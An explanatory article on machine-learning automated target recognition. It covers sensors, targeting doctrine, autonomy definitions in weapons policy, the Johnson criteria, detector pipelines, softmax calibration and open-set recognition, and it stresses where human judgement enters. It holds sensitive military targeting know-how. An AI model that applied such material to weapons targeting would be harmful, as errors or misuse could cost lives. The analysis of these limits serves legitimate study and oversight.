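# Automated target recognition with machine learning: classification, identification and the safety case for human judgement

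## What is automated target recognition, and where does it fit in a decision to strike?

Automated target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to locate objects of military interest in sensor data and assign them to categories. The data may come from a drone's camera, an aircraft's radar or a tank's heat-sensing sight. The traditional objects are tanks, ships and aircraft, but the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* also includes roadside bombs, tunnels, muzzle flashes, enemy fighters and commercial vehicles that carry weapons. The software produces a target report that gives, at a minimum, each object's position in the image and on the map, the categories assigned to it and their estimated probabilities.

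In aided target recognition, the same software cues a human operator, who makes the decision. *Definitions and Performance Measures* states that its purpose is to reduce the operator's workload. When searching a wide area for vehicles, for example, the operator can start with the places the software has marked. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, distinguished the aided and automatic forms by who makes the final decision. In the aided form, the software annotates the image, and a person judges whether the annotations are correct, how much they matter and what to do about them. His example of the fully automatic form is a missile seeker in the last phase of flight, when nobody checks the output.

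In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten projects' tasks included automatic target identification, surveillance processing and support for tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six of the projects told the auditors that their teams had identified risks in operational use.

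Automated target recognition software can inform a decision to kill, so much of the debate about it concerns the person who makes that decision. Officials commonly cite this person's judgement as the protection against wrong strikes. A safety engineer would want that claim set out as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Any such argument depends on where the software and the person each enter the process.

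### Sensors

Three types of sensor supply most of the images used in automated target recognition. A visible-light camera records reflected light and shows shape, colour and markings, but it needs clear air and daylight or another light source. An infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works at night and a running engine stands out. But parts of a vehicle can be the same temperature as the ground behind them, which breaks up the vehicle's outline. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and combines the echoes it collects along the aircraft's flight path, producing an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna than the aircraft could carry. It works in darkness and through cloud, but its images show patterns of strong and weak reflections and look little like photographs.

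The choice of sensor depends on the platform. Ratches explained that the US Army has relied on visible and infrared cameras because its vehicles have limited room and power, while the Navy and Air Force have relied on radar because they work at longer distances.

An operator and the software may work from different data. In an example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the software receives 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, or 16,384 levels of brightness. The human watches 30 frames a second at 8 bits, or 256 levels, with annotations drawn on top. With SAR, the software may receive the full radar signal while the human sees only an image of its strength. A person checking a target report may therefore not see all the data the software used to produce it.

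### Origins

At first, people interpreted radar images by eye. From January 1943, British bombers carried H2S, a radar that drew a rough map of the ground on a screen, and its operator picked out coastlines, rivers and towns. Synthetic aperture radar, which the American engineer Carl Wiley conceived in 1951, eventually made such maps sharp enough to show single vehicles. Finer images of wider areas took people longer to search, which gave engineers a reason to automate part of the work.

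Early methods relied on templates, which are stored pictures or models of known vehicles. The software compared each suspicious patch of the image with the templates and measured the fit. But a tank looks different from every side, and different again with its turret turned, so the library had to be large. A vehicle missing from it matched badly or matched the wrong thing. Engineers also chose features by hand, such as a vehicle's length or the arrangement of its hot spots, and used a statistical method to learn from labelled examples which features went with which vehicle. Neural networks learned the features themselves from the examples. These approaches overlapped for decades. In 2011 Ratches listed all three among the methods the US military had tried, and he judged the available performance largely deficient for what the services needed. He wrote before the big advances in neural-network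 image recognition that began in 2012, so his assessment describes the difficulty of the problem better than the performance of today's software.

Traditional automated target recognition has two stages. A prescreener marks anything that stands out from its surroundings. A classifier then rejects anything marked that only resembles a target and assigns the rest a category, which may be as broad as "vehicle" or as specific as a particular model of tank.

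### The engagement cycle

Recognition is one part of the engagement cycle, which runs from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Soldiers often call this cycle the kill chain. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts that the phrase became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and that "engage" and "assess" were added later. The US military's joint targeting doctrine (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) uses the same six steps for targets that appear at short notice.

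In a hypothetical case, a flatbed truck is parked beside a farm shed some way behind a front line, with long tubes under a tarpaulin on its back. The tubes could be a rocket launcher or irrigation pipes.

Recognition is used in the *find* step. A drone passes over with an infrared camera, and the software draws a box around the truck and labels it "rocket launcher, 0.8". An analyst looks at the box. Under the doctrine, the truck is now an "emerging target", a detection that merits evaluation. Staff can pursue it, keep looking, discard it or add it to the list of things forces must not strike.

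To *fix* the truck, staff point more sensors at it to confirm what it is. They may run the software again, this time on a radar image. They must establish the truck's precise location, estimate how long it will stay vulnerable, and achieve positive identification, the military standard of certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. Software can contribute evidence towards that standard. Under the doctrine, staff can also use other evidence, such as electronic signals and the systems friendly forces use to identify themselves.

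Then the truck drives off, and a sensor has to *track* it. If it disappears under trees and a similar truck comes out on the far side, a person or a system must decide whether it is the same one. When the track breaks, staff are expected under the doctrine to repeat the fix, and possibly the find as well.

The decision to strike is made in the step the doctrine calls *target*. Staff check whether striking the truck would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may fire). They estimate the harm to people and property nearby and choose a weapon. Whoever holds the authority then approves or refuses the strike.

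In the *engage* step, the order goes to a crew, who must receive and understand it. Staff keep watching for changes that could affect the decision, such as a family walking up to the truck. Target recognition may be used again here if the weapon has a seeker that compares the scene ahead with its intended target. Finally, staff *assess* the damage, and software may help by comparing images from before and after the strike. If they confirm a miss, they may get authority to strike again.

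Most of the recognition therefore happens before the main human decision, and the decision depends on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe an object entering the target step as already identified, characterised and located. If the software has mislabelled irrigation pipe and nobody has corrected the label during the fix step, the officer who approves the strike receives the error as an established fact. The steps can also run in parallel. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete all six by itself, and the doctrine accepts that coordination and approval will then be much shorter.

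### Cueing, recommending and firing

The report "rocket launcher, 0.8" can go to three places. The first is an analyst's screen, where it serves as a cue. This is the simplest form of aided recognition. The analyst may be deciding where to point a camera next, with no strike under consideration.

The image report can go into a decision-support system, software that recommends targets or strikes which a person must approve. Such a system might combine the report with intercepted radio traffic and the truck's past movements, rank the truck above other candidates and propose an aircraft to attack it. The US military's Maven Smart System is a well-known example. Although a person makes the final decision, the software has already influenced which candidates that person sees and in what order. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for autonomous weapons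 policy, discussed these tools in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. His interviewer said the real danger was generals who trust their dashboards too much, more than killer drones.

The report can also go to a weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, which Horowitz's office rewrote, defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only what an operator has selected, but it may still use a great deal of recognition. Its software may find and track potential targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and guide the missile to its target, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice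 of target.

Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group. This distinction matters especially for recognition software, which sorts targets by type. If an officer sends a weapon to hit any rocket launcher it finds in a valley, the officer has chosen the type of target but the weapon selects the individual launcher, which makes the weapon autonomous under the directive.

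In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) mentions the choice in a discussion of autonomous weapons, but automatic aiming alone does not make a weapon autonomous in the directive's sense. Whether Bullfrog qualifies depends on whether a person or the system selects the drone to shoot at.

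Others use definitions similar to the American one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) found versions of it in the work of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and noted that it covers some systems that are decades old. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a draft before UN experts in August 2026 refers to technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". How to apply the agreed wording is still unsettled, and Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive needs an update.

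So far, armed forces have used autonomous weapons mainly against enemy missiles, military aircraft and other plainly military objects, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Sari (2026) expects machine learning to widen the range of targets and settings, and the farm truck falls within that wider range.

### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes the same differences by the position of the human. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, matches this shorthand to the directive's categories. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" when the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. A human is "out of the loop" when the weapon, once activated, needs no further human intervention.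 The directive counts a weapon with a human on the loop as a kind of autonomous weapon.

These labels describe the operator's role, not the sophistication of the technology, so the same recogniser can be used under all of them. Suppose it mistakes the truck for a launcher. With a human in the loop, an officer sees the report on a screen and must select the truck before the weapon can attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon starts its attack and an operator has until impact, perhaps a few seconds, to notice the mistake and stop it. With the human out of the loop, the report alone can start the attack, and no operator is standing by to stop it. The recogniser's code and error rate can be the same in all three cases, but a false report may waste a minute of an analyst's time or kill a farmer, depending on what the designer has connected the output to.

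A single weapon can also change category. The directive provides for systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and the National Defense University's *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* gives the example of a missile defence system that carries out an intercept automatically once an operator has authorised it. A description of such a system as having a human "in the loop" also needs to include which decision the human makes and when.

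A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited the department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had already called the supposed human-in-the-loop requirement a myth. The directive's 2023 text supports him, since it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how senior officials may approve weapons that select their own targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

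## What separates detecting, classifying and identifying a target?

Recognition software could correctly label the same object "vehicle", "truck", "rocket launcher" or "BM-21" (a Soviet-designed launcher that carries 40 tubes on a truck). A narrower label usually needs more detail in the image, and it can be wrong in more ways. Engineers arrange the labels in levels, starting with detection, which establishes only that something of possible interest is there. They do not all use the same names for the levels, and "identification" is the most confusing name because some of its meanings do not concern the level of detail.

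### Levels of detail

In a NATO lecture on target recognition, Blacknell and Vignaud set out six levels, from detection to fingerprinting. With a tank, detection separates the object from its background. Classification puts it in a broad group, such as tracked vehicles. Recognition narrows the group to tanks, and identification names the model, such as T-72. Characterization separates variants of the model, such as T-72s with and without external fuel drums. *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines fingerprinting, the finest level, as detecting one particular vehicle, such as the car with the bombers in it.

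From classification to characterization, the software compares what the sensor recorded with stored information about categories of object, using more precise categories at each step. Naming a tank's model, such as the T-72, is therefore still a kind of classification by appearance, and "type identification" is a clearer name for it. Fingerprinting means picking out one T-72 from all the others. To do that, an observer needs a mark that the others lack, or an unbroken track from a place where somebody already knew which tank it was.

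Blacknell and Vignaud give a second official NATO meaning of identification, separating friend from foe, which they call very difficult to automate. Identifying a target in one sense may not identify it in the other. Russia and Ukraine have both fought with T-72s, so even if a recogniser always named the tank's model correctly, a gunner might not know which side it belonged to.

The official wording also changes. NATO (2019) gave the date of agreement for every entry in its glossary of military terms, and warned that the body of agreed terms "changes constantly". Since June 2015 its official reference has been an online database, NATOTerm. The 2019 glossary added the verb "identify", with the French equivalent *donner son identité*, "to give one's identity". That phrase describes a friendly aircraft or patrol announcing itself, whereas Blacknell and Vignaud's two meanings describe an observer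 working out what something is. Anyone citing "the NATO definition" of identification in a contract or test report therefore needs to quote the wording and give its date.

Radar engineers often use "identify" to mean determining a target's type. For example, *A Survey of Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Target Surveillance With Radar Sensors* (2021) describes the core challenge as being to recognise a target and "identify what kind of target has been detected". "Recognise" seems to mean little more than noticing the target, which most other schemes call detection.

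### Johnson's experiments

Much of this vocabulary comes from experiments with people. In the 1950s the US military was developing image intensifiers, which brighten a dim scene electronically, and it needed a way to specify how good they had to be. John Johnson of the Army's engineering laboratories at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, presented one in October 1958.

*Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes Johnson's method. Johnson moved a target away until trained observers could only just detect it. At the same distance, he showed them a pattern of dark and light bars with the same contrast as the target, and made the bars finer until the observers could barely tell them apart. He then counted how many cycles, or pairs of one dark and one light bar, would fit across the target's smallest dimension. He repeated the procedure for judging which way the target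 was facing, recognising it and identifying it. A digital image needs at least two pixels to show a cycle, one for each bar.

Johnson used nine targets: three models of tank, a truck, a half-track, a jeep, a command car, a howitzer and a standing soldier. Each task needed a similar number of cycles for all nine, so he averaged the numbers across targets. Engineers widely adopted these averages as the "Johnson criteria". According to *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), Johnson revised them with Walter Lawson in 1974, and a prediction model called ACQUIRE changed them again in 1990.

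| Level | Usual meaning | Johnson, 1958 | Johnson and Lawson, 1974 | ACQUIRE, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Orientation | Which way it faces | 1.4 | 1.4 | not used |
| Classification | Broad group, such as tracked or wheeled | not used | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Recognition | Class, such as tank or truck | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Identification | Member of the class, such as a model of tank | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

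Each figure is the number of cycles at which a group of observers has a 50% chance of success. ACQUIRE accounts for a target's width as well as its height, so its column is not strictly comparable with the other two.

Individual targets varied a good deal around these averages. Observers needed 5 cycles to identify the half-track and 8 to identify the truck or the soldier. Donohue also pointed out that Johnson published neither his raw data nor his observers' qualifications, so later readers cannot work out how accurate the averages are.

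Johnson did not define his levels either. In 1973 Lucien Biberman defined recognition as discerning the class of an object, such as a house or a truck, and identification as describing it "to the limit of the observer's knowledge", for example as a motel or a pickup truck. An Air Force training text of 1990 used almost the same words, but one of its examples of identification was "an enemy tank". That example brought the friend-or-foe meaning of identification into a scale that measures detail. A sharper picture can show that a building is a motel, but it cannot in general show that a tank is an enemy tank, because the difference may not be visible at any resolution.

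### From cycles to kilometres

The criteria became popular because they turn a camera's specification into a distance. Suppose a tank is 2.3 metres high and each pixel of a camera covers an angle of 0.1 milliradian. One milliradian spans a metre at a distance of one kilometre, so one pixel spans 10 centimetres there. The tank is then 23 pixels high, which makes 11.5 cycles. At twice the distance it has half as many. In general,

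N = h ÷ (2 × α × R)

where N is the number of cycles, h is the height of the target in metres, α is the pixel angle in radians and R is the distance in metres. Solving for distance gives R = h ÷ (2 × α × N), which for this tank and camera comes to 11,500 metres divided by N.

By Johnson's 1958 figures, observers have an even chance of detecting the tank at 11.5 km, when it is two pixels high. They have an even chance of recognising it as a tank at about 2.9 km, when it is eight pixels high, and of identifying the model at about 1.8 km, when it is nearly thirteen. Over most of the range at which they can detect the tank, they will probably be unable to recognise it. Lowering the recognition threshold to 3 cycles (six pixels), as in the 1974 revision, raises the recognition range from 2.9 km to 3.8 km with the same camera.

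An even chance is a low standard for most military purposes. Sjaardema and colleagues give the formula that engineers use for other probabilities, assuming that the observer has unlimited time:

P = (N/N₅₀)ᴱ ÷ (1 + (N/N₅₀)ᴱ), with E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N₅₀)

N₅₀ is the threshold from the table. The formula gives a probability of exactly 50% when N equals N₅₀, about 94% when N is twice N₅₀, and about 11% when N is half of N₅₀. At 2.9 km, observers are therefore almost certain to detect the tank and have a 50% chance of recognising it, but they name the model correctly only about 19% of the time. They need to be within about 900 metres to name it correctly 94% of the time.

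These distances are calculated from geometry alone and don't account for the atmosphere. Haze or smoke can hide a target that covers plenty of pixels. In a simplified example from Sjaardema and colleagues, the chance of detecting a target at the longest range is about 85% in perfectly clear air and about 32% when the air lets through only a tenth of the light. Predicted ranges can also be too short. In 1973, US Navy pilots over the Mediterranean detected ships farther away than an Air Force laboratory had predicted.

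Counting pixels also leaves out contrast. Johnson matched the contrast of his bars to that of the target, so a faint target got a faint pattern. In infrared, a tank nearly as warm as the ground may show less detail than its pixel count suggests.

Clutter, meaning background objects that resemble the target or distract from it, can have an even larger effect. David Schmieder and Marshall Weathersby measured it by dividing a scene into squares about twice the target's height and calculating how much the brightness varied within each. For a 50% chance of detection, their observers needed 0.5 cycles in low clutter, 1 in moderate clutter and 2.5 in high clutter. For the tank in the example, those thresholds give detection ranges of 23 km, 11.5 km and 4.6 km. The single figure of 11.5 km therefore depends on an unstated assumption of moderate clutter.

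Viewing angle and small details also change the result. In the 1974 work, which had only one observer, recognising a battleship took about 3 cycles from the side and 5.5 from the front. In a 2003 study of 12 tanks, which left out giveaway features such as fuel drums, observers needed 7.5 cycles in visible light and 11.5 in infrared. The researcher suspected that the gap came from the loss of paint colour and similar details in infrared. Donohue was assessing Air Force software that had to predict sensor ranges to within 20%. He thought the Johnson criteria were highly unlikely to meet that requirement without significant changes.

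The thresholds also describe people looking at a display, so they do not give the number of pixels a neural network needs. A network may use differences in brightness that the display never shows. It may also fail on a large, clear image of a tank from an angle missing from its training data. Engineers can use the range calculation to judge how much detail a sensor will supply, but they have to test the software to learn what it does with that detail.

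### The Targeting Task Performance metric

The Johnson criteria have a basic fault even for human viewers, because they reduce a sensor to one number, the finest pattern that an observer can make out at the target's contrast. Two cameras with the same limit get the same range, even if one shows the larger shapes of hull and turret crisply and the other shows them faintly. Observers would do better with the first camera.

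In *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) called the criteria "fundamentally flawed" for this reason. The flaw mattered more as cameras became digital and software began to sharpen their images. Sharpening can make coarse detail easier to see without changing the finest visible pattern, and it amplifies noise unevenly. They proposed the Targeting Task Performance metric as a replacement, and it predicted observers' results more accurately in their experiments on recognition and identification.

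The metric takes account of every level of detail that the observer can see, from coarse to fine. At each level it compares the target's contrast with the minimum contrast that an observer using that sensor needs. It adds up the square roots of these ratios, then adjusts the total for the target's size and distance:

V = (√A ÷ R) × ∫ √(C ÷ CTF(ξ)) dξ

A is the target's visible area, R is its distance and C is its contrast with the background. CTF(ξ) is the minimum contrast needed at level of detail ξ, and the integral sums over ξ. V replaces Johnson's N, and V₅₀ is the value at which observers succeed half the time. The metric also corrects for lucky guesses, which models based on Johnson's work did not always do. An observer guessing whether an object is of military importance will be right half the time.

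Sjaardema and colleagues note, however, that no standard set of V₅₀ values exists, so engineers must measure the threshold for each combination of sensor, scene and target. For a set of small boats, for example, it was 14.0 in visible light and 10.6 in one infrared band. The metric also predicts the average performance of a group, so it does not show how well an individual analyst will do on a given night.

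### Taxonomies and decision trees

A programme that builds recognition software has to define its own levels of recognition before it can train or test anything. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes two diagrams for this purpose. A taxonomy arranges objects by what they are, with "T-72" under "tank" and "tank" under a broader group of vehicles. A decision tree shows which of these labels the software can give, usually from coarse to fine. If the software can tell that an object is a T-72 but not which version, it stops there and declares "T-72" and every label above it.

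The categories at each level of a taxonomy exclude one another, but they never cover every vehicle in the world. Designers can add the label "other" for whatever is not on the list. If the list contains only rocket launchers, fuel tankers and troop carriers, and the software has not already rejected the farm truck full of irrigation pipe as clutter, it must divide its probability among those three. "Rocket launcher, 0.8" then means that the truck looks more like a launcher than like a tanker or a troop carrier.

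The names of the levels vary between programmes, so each programme has to define them. The Dismount Identification Friend or Foe programme dealt with people on foot, whom soldiers call dismounts. It counted a person as "identified" once the system had established that they were carrying a large weapon and not a length of timber or a farm tool. This did not establish whether the person was a friend or a foe, since soldiers on both sides carry large weapons. In a system that screens people entering a military base, identification could mean naming the person. A 95% identification rate would therefore mean different things in the two systems.

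Some objects do not fit neatly into a tree, because each label can have only one parent. The SA-19, an air-defence system, comes on tracks and on wheels. A BRDM scout car can carry anti-aircraft missiles, which puts it in two groups. The chapter also lists friend or foe as an ambiguous case, giving the example of an enemy T-72 and a NATO T-72. A designer could draw separate branches for the two, but the software would still need evidence to choose between them.

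Scoring rules raise a similar problem. If a military truck is a target, testers must decide whether reporting the civilian version as a target counts as correct or as a false alarm. They can also put civilian trucks in a "don't care" class, which has no effect on the score. The software could then report every civilian truck as a military one and still get a perfect score.

The decision tree may not match how the software works. Some recognisers compare an image only with individual models and work out the broader class afterwards. Others use a separate neural network for each level, and these networks can disagree. One could classify a target as a truck while another identifies it as a particular model of tank. An operator who sees only the most specific label would not know about the conflict.

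People, at least, tend to confuse vehicles that have similar visible features. In a 1996 study that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, O'Kane, Biederman and Cooper arranged vehicles in a tree by these features. How often people confused two vehicles depended strongly on how far apart the vehicles were in the tree. A friendly T-72 and an enemy T-72 of the same version may have all of these features in common.

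### Four meanings of identification

"Have you identified it?" can therefore be any of four questions:

- Which model is it?
- Which individual vehicle or person is it?
- Whose side is it on?
- May our forces attack it?

A detailed enough image can often show a target's model. Telling which individual target it is requires a distinguishing mark or a continuous track. Determining its allegiance may depend on a radio signal or on knowing where friendly units are. Permission to attack also depends on legal status, so identifying an enemy tank is not enough if its crew has surrendered.

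The answers are easy to confuse because they share the word "identify". Suppose a company tests its recogniser on images of known vehicles and truthfully reports that it "identifies" 95% of T-72s, meaning that it recognises the model. A staff officer reads the figure in a briefing and later sees "T-72, identified" on a screen. The officer, who is used to the term "positive identification", may take this to mean that the vehicle is a legitimate target, when the system has only determined its model. This misunderstanding can arise without anyone lying or making a mistake with the software.

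A hypothetical sector contains 100 T-72s, 60 enemy and 40 friendly. The recogniser performs as it did in the test and correctly names 95 of them, 57 enemy and 38 friendly. All 95 reports are correct by the company's standard, but if the officer treats each one as permission to fire, 38 of the 95 attacks will be on friendly crews. A perfect recogniser would not lower that share, because it would name all 100 tanks and 40 of them would still be friendly. To lower it, the officer needs evidence about whose tanks they are, such as a reply from a friendly transponder or an up-to-date map of friendly positions.

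## How does a machine-learning system turn an image into a target label?

Recognition software produces a label such as "T-72" in several steps, most of which discard parts of the image. The last step usually scores each category on a list, and people can easily mistake that score for the chance that the label is correct.

### The prescreener and the classifier

A vehicle covers a tiny part of a radar image that may show several square kilometres. Comparing every patch of the image with every stored vehicle at every angle would take a great deal of computing, so the traditional two-stage design uses a quick, crude prescreener to narrow down what the classifier has to examine. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes an early version from Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at MIT.

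Its prescreener looked for bright spots. A single brightness limit for the whole image would work badly, because woods, roads and wet fields reflect different amounts of radar energy. The constant-false-alarm-rate test instead compares each small cell of the image with its own surroundings. The software takes a ring of 80 cells around the one it is testing, with a gap in between so that the rest of a vehicle does not count as background. It works out the average brightness of the ring and the standard deviation, which measures how much the brightness varies. It flags the cell if

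(brightness of cell − average of ring) ÷ standard deviation of ring > K

where K is a threshold that the engineers choose. If the ring has an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, and K is 4, the software flags any cell brighter than 36. In a patchier area with the same average and a standard deviation of 10, a cell has to be brighter than 60.

The test is named for the constant rate of false alarms that a given K produces everywhere when background brightness follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). A square kilometre contains a million one-metre cells, so a K of 3 would produce about 1,350 false alarms and a K of 4 about 32. Sharp radar images rarely follow the bell curve, so the rate is not constant in practice, but Novak and colleagues still found the test effective.

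The software grouped neighbouring flagged cells and cut out a square about 37 metres wide around each group. A discriminator then measured the texture inside each square, because a few very bright points usually supply much of the energy a vehicle reflects, while trees and bushes reflect it more evenly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers now treat this step as part of detection, which is why some descriptions count three stages and others two. Finally, the classifier compared each remaining object with stored images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer from 72 angles. It chose the best match, or "clutter" if no match reached a minimum score.

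In the 1993 tests, false alarms fell from about 30 per square kilometre after the prescreener to 3 after the discriminator and 0.3 after the classifier. The prescreener found 82% of the camouflaged vehicles, and the later stages cut that to 70%. Later stages cannot recover a target that the prescreener misses, so engineers set its threshold low and accept a long list of candidates. In an example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, one prescreener must forward 8 candidates per image to include 95% of the targets, and a worse one must forward 64.

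A classifier can also have the option to declare an object "unknown". Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, tested this option on a classifier with templates for ten vehicles. They showed it 499 images of two vehicles that it had no templates for, a Humvee and an M35 truck. At a resolution of 0.3 metres, it correctly declared 438 of them unknown. At 1 metre, it declared only 197 unknown and gave the rest the names of vehicles it had templates for. At the finer resolution, it also wrongly declared a T-72 unknown in 39 of 255 images because the tank had fuel drums on the back, unlike the T-72 used to make the templates.

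### A neural detector, step by step

According to Zhou and colleagues, radar recognition moved from hand-designed to learned features in the 2010s. Faster R-CNN, a popular detector, keeps the older separation into two steps, with one part of the network proposing regions and another classifying them. Researchers adapted it to radar in several ways, such as letting its bounding boxes tilt to fit ships lying at an angle.

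To prepare the training data, people draw a box around each vehicle in thousands of images and enter its category. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes these labels as expert opinion more than absolute truth, with some errors expected. The network is a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each training image, the training program measures how far the network's output is from the human labels and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.

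The network learns features, which are patterns that help to separate the categories. Early layers typically respond to edges and bright points, and later ones to combinations of them, such as the outline of a turret. Nobody specifies these features, so they can come from the background as well as the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the centre of every image in MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles, leaving only a thin frame of background. A network trained and tested on these frames still labelled the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

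A trained detector such as Faster R-CNN lays thousands of boxes of various sizes and shapes over a new image, estimates which ones contain an object and shifts their edges for a better fit. For each of the most promising boxes, it then calculates a raw score for every category, usually including "background". Other designs find the boxes and the categories in a single pass.

The software usually draws several boxes around the same truck. To remove the duplicates, it keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any others of the same category that overlap it too much. It measures overlap by dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels cover 120, so their overlap is 0.67, and a limit of 0.5 would remove the lower-scoring one. The same rule can delete the box around a real truck parked tightly against another.

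The software then drops every box whose score is below a threshold, and the operator never sees those boxes. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed targets. *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that a threshold may not give the same performance on new data as it did in testing.

### Softmax

Raw scores can be any positive or negative numbers. Many classifiers turn them into figures that look like probabilities with the softmax formula:

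pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the raw score for category i, n is the number of categories and e is about 2.718. The exponential makes every figure positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to one. With three categories, the calculation might look like this:

| Category | Raw score z | e^z | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4.00 | 54.60 | 0.90 |
| Truck | 1.45 | 4.26 | 0.07 |
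| Armoured personnel carrier | 0.60 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 60.68 | 1.00 |

The operator may see only "tank, 0.9". Some detectors score each category separately, so their scores need not add up to one.

### Why 0.9 for "tank" is not a 90% chance

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Subtracting 5 from each raw score in the table gives −1.00, −3.55 and −4.40, and the softmax score for "tank" is still 0.90. A combine harvester that matches all three categories badly can therefore get the same softmax score for "tank" as a real tank, as long as it matches "tank" a little less badly than the other two.

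The score also depends on assumptions about base rates. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, such estimates often assume that all categories are equally common and that the training data represent the data in use. Suppose the network in the example learned from equal numbers of tanks, trucks and carriers, but the vehicles in the area are 90% trucks, 5% tanks and 5% carriers. Multiplying each softmax score by the category's real share gives 0.045 for the tank, 0.063 for the truck and 0.0015 for the carrier. The tank then has 41% of the total and the truck 58%, so the object is more likely to be a truck.

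Even with the right base rates, a network may be badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match how often it is right. Of 100 objects that a well-calibrated system scores at 0.9, about 90 will have the correct label. Neural networks are often overconfident, partly because training keeps rewarding larger gaps between raw scores after the network already has the right answer. A common correction divides all the raw scores by a constant. If the constant is 2, the confidence for "tank" in the example falls from 0.90 to 0.68, but "tank" still ranks first. Engineers choose the constant using labelled images kept out of training, so it may be wrong for a sensor or landscape that those images do not cover.

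None of these corrections shows whose tank it is. If 60% of the tanks belong to the enemy, as in the earlier T-72 example, a 41% chance of a tank means about a 25% chance of an enemy tank.

### Closed-set and open-set recognition

A closed-set classifier must give every object one of the labels it learned, while an open-set classifier can also reject an object. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) formally defines the open-set problem as one where training covers categories 1 to K, but objects encountered in use may also belong to category K + 1, which stands for everything else. The classifier has to label the known objects correctly and reject the unknown ones.

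The simplest method is to reject any object whose highest score is low. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, points out that this assumes unknown objects will get low scores, and that the range of possible unknowns is very large. This test would not reject the combine harvester with a score of 0.9. *MVT* (2025), in its review of satellite-image methods, mentions OpenMax, an early alternative for neural networks. OpenMax also uses an object's features, estimating how unusual they are for each known category and giving some of the probability to "unknown". The same review describes detectors that set unknown objects aside and learn them as new categories once a person has labelled them.

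Classifiers that are better at recognising known classes may also be better at rejecting unknown ones. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) cites earlier work that found a significant correlation between the two abilities. This is encouraging, but the correlation may not hold for military targets, which, unlike plankton, can be deliberately camouflaged or placed beside decoys.

An incomplete library can also cause errors on vehicles that the network has learned. Shaya trained networks on 40 types of civilian vehicle from ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar dataset. In one experiment, 30 types had training images from both a shallow and a steep viewing angle, and the other 10 had only shallow ones. On steep test images of those 10 types, the networks gave the correct name 9% of the time and the name of one of the other 30 types 89.5% of the time. They seem to have learned that a steep view meant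 one of the types they had seen from that angle. When no type had steep training images, the networks named the same 10 types correctly in 22% of the steep test images.

Shaya calls these mistakes confident, but the experiment counted labels and did not report confidence scores. The networks also had no "unknown" label, so the result does not show whether an open-set method would have caught the errors. Shaya suggests that, even without a better network, the software could refer an image to an analyst when the closest training images of a candidate vehicle come from a very different angle. This is possible because the software usually knows the viewing angle.

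### Foundation models and vision-language models

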